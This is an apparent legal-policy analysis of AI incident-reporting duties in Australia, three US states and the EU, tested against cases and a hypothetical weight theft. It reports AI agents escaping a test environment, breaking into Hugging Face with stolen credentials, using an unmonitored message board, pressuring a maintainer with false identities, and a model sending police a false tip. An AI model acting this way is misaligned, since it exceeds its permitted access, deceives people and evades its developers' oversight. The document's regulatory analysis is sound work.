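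The proposed offence makes the problem harder. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone working for a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone in charge knew about the bribe.

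Nobody at OpenAI meant to break into the portal, but an offence of this kind would let prosecutors ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to keep the agent out. A good incident report would give them most of what they needed, because it explains what the model did and which safeguards were missing. If the new protection left police functions intact, as the existing rules do, a report could at least lead the police to the company. The company would then have a reason to write very little, just as American developers do because of the FTC's investigation.

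The conflict is smaller than it looks, though, because the reports that most need candour are often about events that nobody would want to prosecute. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts that the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorised actions outside the test environment in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. Australia could fully protect reports of near misses like this and lose almost nothing, since an offence of failing to prevent harm would rarely apply to them.

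When a model has caused serious harm, full protection would be harder to justify. Families of people who died would reasonably object if a company could avoid prosecution by filing a report on time. Parliament could still keep the report itself out of court, let the police collect their own evidence, and allow a judge to reduce the sentence for a prompt report. One law can therefore encourage companies to report and still expose them to prosecution, provided that the offence covers only serious harm. An offence broad enough to cover the Medicare intrusion, which Albanese called minor, would probably do more harm than good by discouraging reports. When reporters asked him whether the proposed laws would have covered the intrusion, he gave no direct answer.

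If the thief in the example used the stolen model to attack a hospital, a prosecutor might argue that the developer was responsible for a model that had engaged in harmful conduct. That risk would give the developer a strong reason to keep quiet just after the theft, when a warning would be most useful. The drafters could avoid this by excluding harm that a thief directs, or by protecting developers that report a theft promptly.

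### Objections, and the state of the law

Some critics think the threat of criminal penalties will deter investment in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* argues that AI companies may hesitate to build the data centres the government wants if their executives could go to prison. The offence as described applies to companies, so the fear of prison may be premature. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, by contrast, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that fines hardly affect them. Neither argument is a strong objection to a simple reporting duty, which costs a large developer little and which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would accept.

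The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, raised a more practical worry about staffing, asking where the government would find people able to test models and investigate serious incidents. The society has an interest in the answer, but the government's record makes the question fair. The national audit office (ANAO) had earlier found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only partly effective. Marles said in November that the review had found Australia's cybersecurity agencies to be "among the best in the world", which may be true of the ASD, but OpenAI's email went to Services Australia.

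In early October the government hoped to introduce the bill before the end of 2026, but by November it planned to do so in 2027. Albanese said that the national standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government, but how long they would have to do so was still undecided. The parliamentary committee's final report, which came out by early December, also calls for clear deadlines and for independent evaluators with the same sort of access to a developer as its employees, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

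OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised technical support and an Australian taskforce to recommend improvements to incident reporting. But until parliament passes a reporting law, a developer that finds its agent inside an Australian server can decide whether to tell anyone, unless an older duty applies.

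## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have already enacted a reporting duty, while Australia is still drafting its own. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It gives no start date for incident reports, but under the state's default rules the duty can't begin before 2027. Under all three laws, developers report to state offices, and the police are involved only in emergencies. None would require a developer to report the example theft.

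### Who must report, and which incidents

California legislated first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. All three require incident reports from every "frontier developer", meaning any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and the states can fine only large developers for failing to report. A small laboratory with a very capable model and a two-person security team could therefore ignore the duty without risking a fine.

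The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
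4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user.

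These thresholds are so high that neither the Tumbler Ridge shooting nor the attacks by the hackers Anthropic called GTG-1002 would have been reportable. The shooter killed eight people herself. The hackers approved the main steps of their attacks and broke into only a few organisations.

Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet done any harm, which makes it the most useful part of the definition for early warning. A model that hides its activity from its developer may have no victim, so nobody would think to call the police.

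### California's two recipients

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a police force or a public safety agency.

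This division is sensible because police can evacuate a building or arrest someone the same night, while the state office can take longer to look at what went wrong.

The drafting weakens the 24-hour duty, though, because the duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a terrorist group steals a model's weights and announces that it will use them to design a pathogen. Until someone gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the developer doesn't have to warn anyone within 24 hours, or at all. Most developers would call the FBI anyway, and a court might read the wording broadly, but an emergency rule shouldn't depend on either.

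It is also slightly unclear whether a developer that has told the police must still report to the Office of Emergency Services. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, which could mean that the 24-hour report replaces the 15-day one. The better reading is that both apply, since otherwise the office might never hear about the most dangerous incidents. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving out "subject to".

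New York and Illinois kept the emergency rule but chose different recipients for the reports and a shorter deadline for ordinary cases. The table draws on the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the attorney general |
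| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
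| First public summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The report can be very short. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' forms will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain how it detected the incident, what warnings it had or what it has repaired. It may send an amended report later but doesn't have to. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim, such as an organisation whose server its model broke into.

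Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could itself have reported the July attack to California. However, the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest.

Large developers have a second duty that might prove more valuable. Every three months, unless they set or agree another schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face start during internal use, before customers have access to the models. But a company that carries out few assessments has little to summarise. In their commentary on the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments encourages companies to skip them or do them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them.

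### How New York narrowed its law

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader bill. It required reports of "safety incidents", which included the theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised access to them, a critical failure of technical controls, unauthorised use of a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

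Developers would have had 72 hours to report to both the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this bill in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to replace most of it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her official explanation that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".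 She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

Her complaint had some merit. "Unauthorized use of a frontier model" could cover a teenager using his father's account, and only the vague condition about increased risk excluded such cases. But the provision on stolen weights was among the clearest in the bill, and the replacement limited it to thefts that injure or kill someone. The legislature could have tightened the vague categories without narrowing the provision on theft.

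Lawmakers did save the short deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul's proposal, like California's law, gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. The final Act keeps the original bill's 72-hour limit and reasonable-belief test. This was probably the less important half of the argument, because if someone has stolen a model's weights, a report after 15 days is far better than none.

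New York also changed who receives the reports, which will now go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, which may explain the change. Hochul's wish for more specific obligations doesn't explain it, and neither does consistency with California, which uses an emergency agency much like the one New York dropped.

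The legislatures' statements of purpose fit each state's choice of agency. California's says that reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's uses nearly the same sentence but says only "monitor effectively". Financial regulators are used to monitoring companies, but they would not be expected to manage an emergency such as an evacuation.

Illinois chose its emergency and homeland security agency and the attorney general to receive reports, essentially the pair that New York had just given up. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes the bill's sponsor on the need for "transparency, accountability and public safety", which would fit almost any recipient.

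In New York, a developer that reports an incident can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The legislature's original bill contained almost the same sentence, and the protection remained through all the revisions, although Berman and Oberfield (2025) credit the governor with it in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

### The example theft

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, neither the theft clause nor the loss-of-control clause applies, because both require death or bodily injury. The deception clause doesn't apply either, because no model has deceived its developer.

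The remaining category is catastrophic harm, and the theft probably does not qualify. The laws define property to include intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could easily be worth more than $1 billion, but it is doubtful that the developer has lost any property, because it still has its own copy. The laws also specifically exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares. In addition, the incident must involve a frontier model attacking, committing a crime or escaping control, and here a person stole the weights. If the thief had instead sent unsupervised AI agents to break in, a lawyer could at least argue that the theft was reportable, though it would be strange for the duty to report to depend on that difference.

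The injury requirement also produces odd results. If the thief broke a guard's wrist while getting to the servers, the theft would arguably become reportable, although the stolen weights would be no more dangerous. If the thief used the model to hurt someone a year later, the developer would have to report once it discovered the connection, which would be too late for the state to help prevent the injury.

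SB 53 uses a broader definition of a critical safety incident in its whistleblower protections, where the term includes a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps to determine which employees get protection, but it doesn't affect what the company must report.

Those employees could still report a theft. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff responsible for such risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or their own superiors about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Had the law existed in 2023, it might have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner when he warned OpenAI's board about the company's security. Illinois has a similar rule, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

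The attorney general could then use another part of the law. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it secures the weights of unreleased models, and it can be fined for not following that framework. A theft might show that the developer's security fell short of what it published. So a California developer whose weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft, and it has a reason not to, because it may already have broken the law.

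New York's original Act would probably have covered the theft, but the developer would still have had to accept that it was evidence of a greater risk of mass harm. That would have been hard to deny if the thief worked for a hostile government and the model could help design weapons. If the thief seemed to want only a cheap chatbot, the developer's lawyers could have argued that the theft did not increase the risk.

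### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but all three states share the definition, so the answer would be much the same in each. Arnold and Llerena rule out the three categories that require actual harm, which leaves the deception clause. The breach has to satisfy every part of that clause. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings, and some of the facts they lacked are now available.

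They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its test with stolen information. But they also think the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and they point out that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. The August findings don't settle this. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, which weakens the idea that they meant to pass off stolen answers as their own. The secret-looking message board suggests deception, but the agents may have used it only because it was convenient, and a company's failure to monitor a channel doesn't necessarily mean that its agents are hiding it.

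The clause also requires that the model use deception to subvert its developer's controls. This may be the biggest obstacle, and Arnold and Llerena say little about it. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls by getting out of the test environment through a software flaw, but exploiting a flaw, like picking a lock, doesn't deceive anyone. Logging in with stolen credentials is closer to deception, because it amounts to posing as somebody else. However, the agents did that to Hugging Face, and the clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer".

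The exception for tests is easier to settle. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so its lawyers could say that it had designed the test to elicit this behaviour. Arnold and Llerena answer that the test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, and that nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company. They are probably right, because the exception makes sense on the grounds that a developer shouldn't have to report a model for doing what a test was designed to elicit.

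Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and cost relatively little. This seems too lenient toward the developer, since the clause concerns risk and one breach without serious harm proves little about that. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. METR's finding that about 700 of them joined the attack also makes a billion-dollar incident easier to imagine. A court might still ask whether the breach revealed a greater risk than OpenAI already knew about.

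Arnold and Llerena were therefore right to doubt that OpenAI had to report, but the deception requirement is probably a bigger problem than the level of risk. The requirement also excludes other incidents. The Claude model that sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip clearly lied, but not to Anthropic. The agent that got into the Medicare portal worked around the Australian government's blocks, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI.

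If the breach did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it realised that its own agents were responsible. It may have filed a report as a precaution. Under New York's 72-hour rule it would have had until 23 July. However, New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so whether the act would cover it could depend on where the company's engineers and servers were.

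A more general problem with a definition this complicated is that, under these laws, the developer has to decide whether an incident meets it before reporting. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need more information to tell whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, and a report is meant to give them that information. If the developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify, nobody in the state government knows that there was a decision to check.

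### Who else can read a report

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or hacker can't get a copy by filing one. In California and Illinois, officials can still send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. New York's office can share reports with other "governmental entities", which could include a city police force, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.

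The FBI can receive a report from any of the three states, but only if an official decides to send it, and none of the laws sets a deadline for sending it. A developer that wants the FBI to pursue an intruder quickly should call the FBI itself.

None of these provisions mentions sending reports to other AI developers. The states must publish anonymised, combined summaries each year of the incidents they have reviewed. These may help lawmakers notice patterns, but a developer with the same weakness as the victim might have to wait a year to read about it. There are also so few frontier developers that readers could probably guess which one a summary describes.

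Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of developers' internal-use assessments, since these are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. Their criticism applies to California and Illinois, which allow officials to pass on incident reports but don't extend that permission to summaries of the assessments. New York has largely addressed the problem, because its office may share both.

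None of the three laws restricts how a report can be used. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the report at the same time as the emergency agency and is the only official who can sue over a failure to report. A developer's lawyers will presumably keep the report short, and because the law requires so little, it may be hard to tell a guarded report from a frank one.

A developer may eventually be able to send its reports to the federal government instead. All three laws let the state recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, and a developer can then meet the state's reporting requirements by following it. New York would still receive a copy of each report. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it then failed to follow the federal document, even if that document was voluntary guidance. It is uncertain whether the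 state laws will last that long. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

### What the state offices can do

California's Office of Emergency Services has the weakest powers over developers. SB 53 requires it to review their reports, but does not let it demand documents, inspect a company or order repairs. The office can make regulations only to recognise federal standards. The law provides no dedicated money for the work, so the office depends on the ordinary state budget. It houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so it should have staff who understand intrusions, though they may not understand frontier models.

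New York's office will be in a better position because it can write rules to implement the Act, and the legislature specifically mentioned further reporting requirements for "post-critical safety incident information". The office could ask how a company detected an incident and whether it had seen earlier signs, both questions that Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer. It might even try to require reports of thefts that injure nobody, but a developer would object that the legislature had removed exactly that requirement, and a court could well agree.

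Large developers will pay for New York's office in proportional shares, and Illinois will charge them for its costs in the same way. This should protect both offices from budget cuts elsewhere. Both states require large developers to register and name three contacts for officials. New York's office will therefore know whom to call if it hears of an incident at night or on a weekend, but the Act doesn't ensure that the office will have anyone on duty then.

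None of the three laws sets a minimum number of staff or requires the recipients to employ AI specialists. Illinois relies partly on outside experts. From 2028, large developers there must pay for an annual independent audit of whether they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and the auditors must have worked with specialists in frontier-model safety. Developers send the audit report to the state but can first redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Such an audit might reveal weak protection for model weights before anyone steals them, which an incident report cannot do.

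The attorneys general have to enforce the reporting duties in court, and the fines are small. Only companies with revenue above $500 million can be fined, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a tiny fraction of that for the largest developers. A company that feared lawsuits, lost customers or an FTC investigation could easily decide that reporting would cost more than staying silent. New York's original maximum of $10 million would have been better, though still modest for companies of this size. Executives may worry more about the embarrassment of being caught hiding an incident than about the fine.

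It will take time to find out whether the duties work. New York and Illinois cannot enforce theirs before 2027. In California, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't obtain them, and the first summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. If that summary shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, the definition excluded what did happen, or somebody failed to report.

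### What Arnold and Llerena would change

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or failures of safety and security. They argue mainly that if developers report only deaths and massive damage, the government learns nothing it wouldn't have known anyway. They add that current laws require so little in each report that the laws could reasonably cover more kinds of incident, and they would keep narrow definitions for duties that require much more work. They also want agencies to be able to adjust the categories by regulation, because some kinds of incident will matter less once officials understand them.

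This argument is persuasive for the theft of model weights, because few companies train frontier models and they shouldn't be losing their weights often enough to overwhelm anyone with reports. A requirement to report unexpected model behaviour would need a threshold, such as the model accessing somebody else's systems.

They would give developers more time to report many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that engineers could deal with the problem first. When speed still matters, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later, much as Wei and Heim do. That would work well enough for the state office. But victims can't always wait, as the open flaw in the Medicare portal showed, so any longer deadline for reporting to the state should come with a separate duty to tell the affected organisation immediately.

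They also doubt that states should receive the most serious information. States often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security, and a report that stays in an agency with limited authority brings the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. This is a good reason to report the example theft to the federal government as well, but not to wait for a federal law, since a state office that learns of the theft can pass the report to Washington.

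The legislatures could fix most of the problem with theft by changing the first clause of the definition to cover any unauthorised copying of weights to a place outside the developer's control. Developers would then have to report the example theft, but not an engineer who opened a folder of weights without permission. Simply deleting the words about death and injury would go too far, because the clause would then cover the engineer too. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions each year, but its instructions cover only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

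## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union comes closer than any of the three American states to requiring developers to report the example theft. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the company. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has none of these powers.

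### What developers must report, and how soon

The duty, set out in Article 55, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Any company that offers such a model in the EU has to comply, wherever it is based. However, Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, that the AI Office can grant waivers.

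These developers must report serious incidents, and possible ways of correcting them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate they must also tell national authorities. The Act gives no number of days. Independent experts supplied the numbers in a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these deadlines for a first report:

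| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including copied model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A developer gets twice as long to report a death as a security breach, which makes sense because the police will usually know about a death already, while a breach may be spreading to other companies. The Code has no equivalent of California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, so reporting under it does not replace a call to the police.

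The list also covers misuse. If hackers like the group Anthropic called GTG-1002 used a model to break into European companies, the developer would apparently have five days to report the break-ins. If a developer suspected that conversations with its model had contributed to a shooting, it would have ten days.

The first report must include the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and what the developer has done in response. The developer can also recommend what the authorities should do. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must cover the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as near misses. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

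This is far more than the "short and plain statement" that the American states require. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so under the Code its first report was due by 25 July. After OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, Arnold and Llerena still wanted to know how the company had detected the breach and how long that had taken. A signatory that doesn't yet know such details can leave them out of its first report, but it has to say that they are missing and add them later.

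### Does the duty cover the example theft?

The Code's list describes the example theft almost exactly. Its definition of copied weights covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor, even if nobody is hurt. Taken literally, the definition would include an engineer who opened a folder of weights without permission, but only a "serious" breach has to be reported.

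The trouble is that the Code can't override the Act. Where the Code uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails, and "serious incident" is one of those terms. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition. It requires an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
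- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list includes neither copied weights nor cybersecurity breaches in general, so a developer could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that have already caused one of the listed harms. The developer could also argue that legislators chose to deal with theft through prevention, because Article 55 separately requires developers to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity, and the Act's introduction mentions model theft in connection with that duty.

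The AI Office could reasonably answer that the weights of a frontier model may be worth billions because nobody else has them, so losing that secrecy could count as serious harm to property. This argument is much harder to make under the American state laws, which have higher thresholds. Signatories to the Code also accept that they should interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. A company that signed a document with a deadline for reporting stolen weights would find it awkward to claim that the deadline almost never applies. A signatory probably has to report the theft, but the EU should not have left this open to argument.

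If the theft is not a serious incident, it is at least a near miss, and the AI Office might still learn of it through the developer's Model Report. A signatory sends the AI Office this report before releasing a model, to explain why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when something, such as a near miss, seriously undermines that explanation. Stolen weights would do that, because a thief can remove the safeguards the explanation relies on. However, the developer only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to send it. An unreleased model may have no Model Report to update.

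### Developers that did not sign

Meta refused to sign the Code, so the Code's deadlines do not apply to it. The company must still comply with Article 55, including the duty to report without undue delay. A developer that has not signed has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects a company that hasn't signed the Code to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's and identifying the gaps. It also warns that such a company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. If Meta decided to report serious breaches within thirty days, it would have to explain why it needed that long when other developers could report them within five.

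A non-signatory, though, has a better excuse than a signatory for not reporting the example theft, because it never accepted the Code's list. This gives developers a reason not to sign. The simplest remedy would be to add the copying of model weights to the Act's definition, which applies whether or not a developer has signed.

Signing the Code does not protect a developer from penalties either. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission can fine a signatory that breaks the Act.

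### What the AI Office can do with a report

If a developer reports the example theft on the fifth day, the AI Office could begin with a formal request for information under Article 91, asking for access logs, security assessments and records of earlier warnings. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

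If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, using its own staff or outside experts. The developer may have to give the evaluators access to the model and its source code. An evaluation would be especially useful after a theft, because it could establish what the thief can now do. The FBI would be better at finding the thief, but it might not know whether the stolen model could help someone design a weapon.

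Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Withdrawal makes sense if the model itself is dangerous to use, but after a theft it would mostly hurt the developer's European customers, since the thief would still have a copy. Requiring the developer to fix the security failure would be more useful.

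The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the outlet that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

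After a theft, the AI Office can question the developer and test the model. But Articles 91 and 92 do not let it search a suspect's home or seize his laptop, as the FBI did in the Ding case, so someone still has to report the theft to the police.

The developer also has some reason to be wary of the AI Office. The signatories recognise in the Code that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", but the Commission can still use the facts in it. A report of stolen weights raises the question of whether the developer met its duty to keep them secure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares the principle to data-breach notices under European privacy law, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, and adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

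A developer that stays silent about a breach takes a larger risk in the EU than in California, both because of the fines and because its employees and contractors can report it through the AI Office's online tool. The tool lets them file a report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Leopold Aschenbrenner could have used something like it in 2023. Outsiders have fewer options. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool excludes the duties in Article 55, and a separate channel is only for companies that build products on somebody else's model. However, the Code asks developers to tell users and other third parties about any direct channel for reporting incidents.

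It is hard to judge whether the AI Office has enough people for this work. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and many of them work on other parts of the Act or on promoting European AI. The figure does not show how many could read intrusion logs or evaluate a frontier model. Outside experts can help with an evaluation, but a permanent employee still has to recognise that a first report is urgent.

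### Which incidents the AI Office heard about in 2026

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). The paper concludes that the Act required a report in this case but might not require one for future incidents.

One reason for doubt is an exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the market in a restricted version, which strengthens the case for a duty to report. If the unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the attack.

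The exemption could also matter for the example theft, because a thief would often prefer a developer's newest model, which may not be on the market yet. A burglary is not research or testing, but the developer could argue that the Act does not yet apply to the model at all. The Code is meant to cover a model's whole life, including development before release, but it can't extend the Act's scope.

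In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a second incident. Four researchers had discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems were using DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results, share links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents also tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

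Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said officials were examining the report and were in close contact with OpenAI, but he would not say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had found its agents.

OpenAI did not formally report another incident, involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports, citing a Commission spokesperson, that the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. The headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. OpenAI may have decided that the incident fell below the threshold. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026), the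 company plans to develop its own standards for when and how to report such incidents. That could be useful, but it is the regulator's job to say what the law requires.

The AI Office can demand the evidence behind a decision like this, and it made its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about the security of their models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and did not concern security incidents. Some press reports mentioned this larger set alongside the DseWiki case, which could give the impression that the EU was investigating all of those companies over rogue agents.

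The Commission did not publicly name the companies in the first set. In October, however, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, described requests on the same subjects, which were probably the August requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, says the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the attack on Hugging Face and the three intrusions by Claude. The AI Office had reportedly found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

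Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation, although a request for information formally comes before any compliance proceedings. Constantin also notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. But within about six weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, a public authority was asking the companies questions to which they could not safely give incomplete answers.

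### Who else may see a report

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for information they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules are sensible because the AI Office could accumulate reports that show how to break into AI companies.

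EU freedom-of-information law covers the Commission's files, but the Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm public security. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. These exceptions protect the technical details of a theft fairly well, though less simply than the complete exemptions in the American state laws. The Commission can still confirm that a report exists, as Regnier did.

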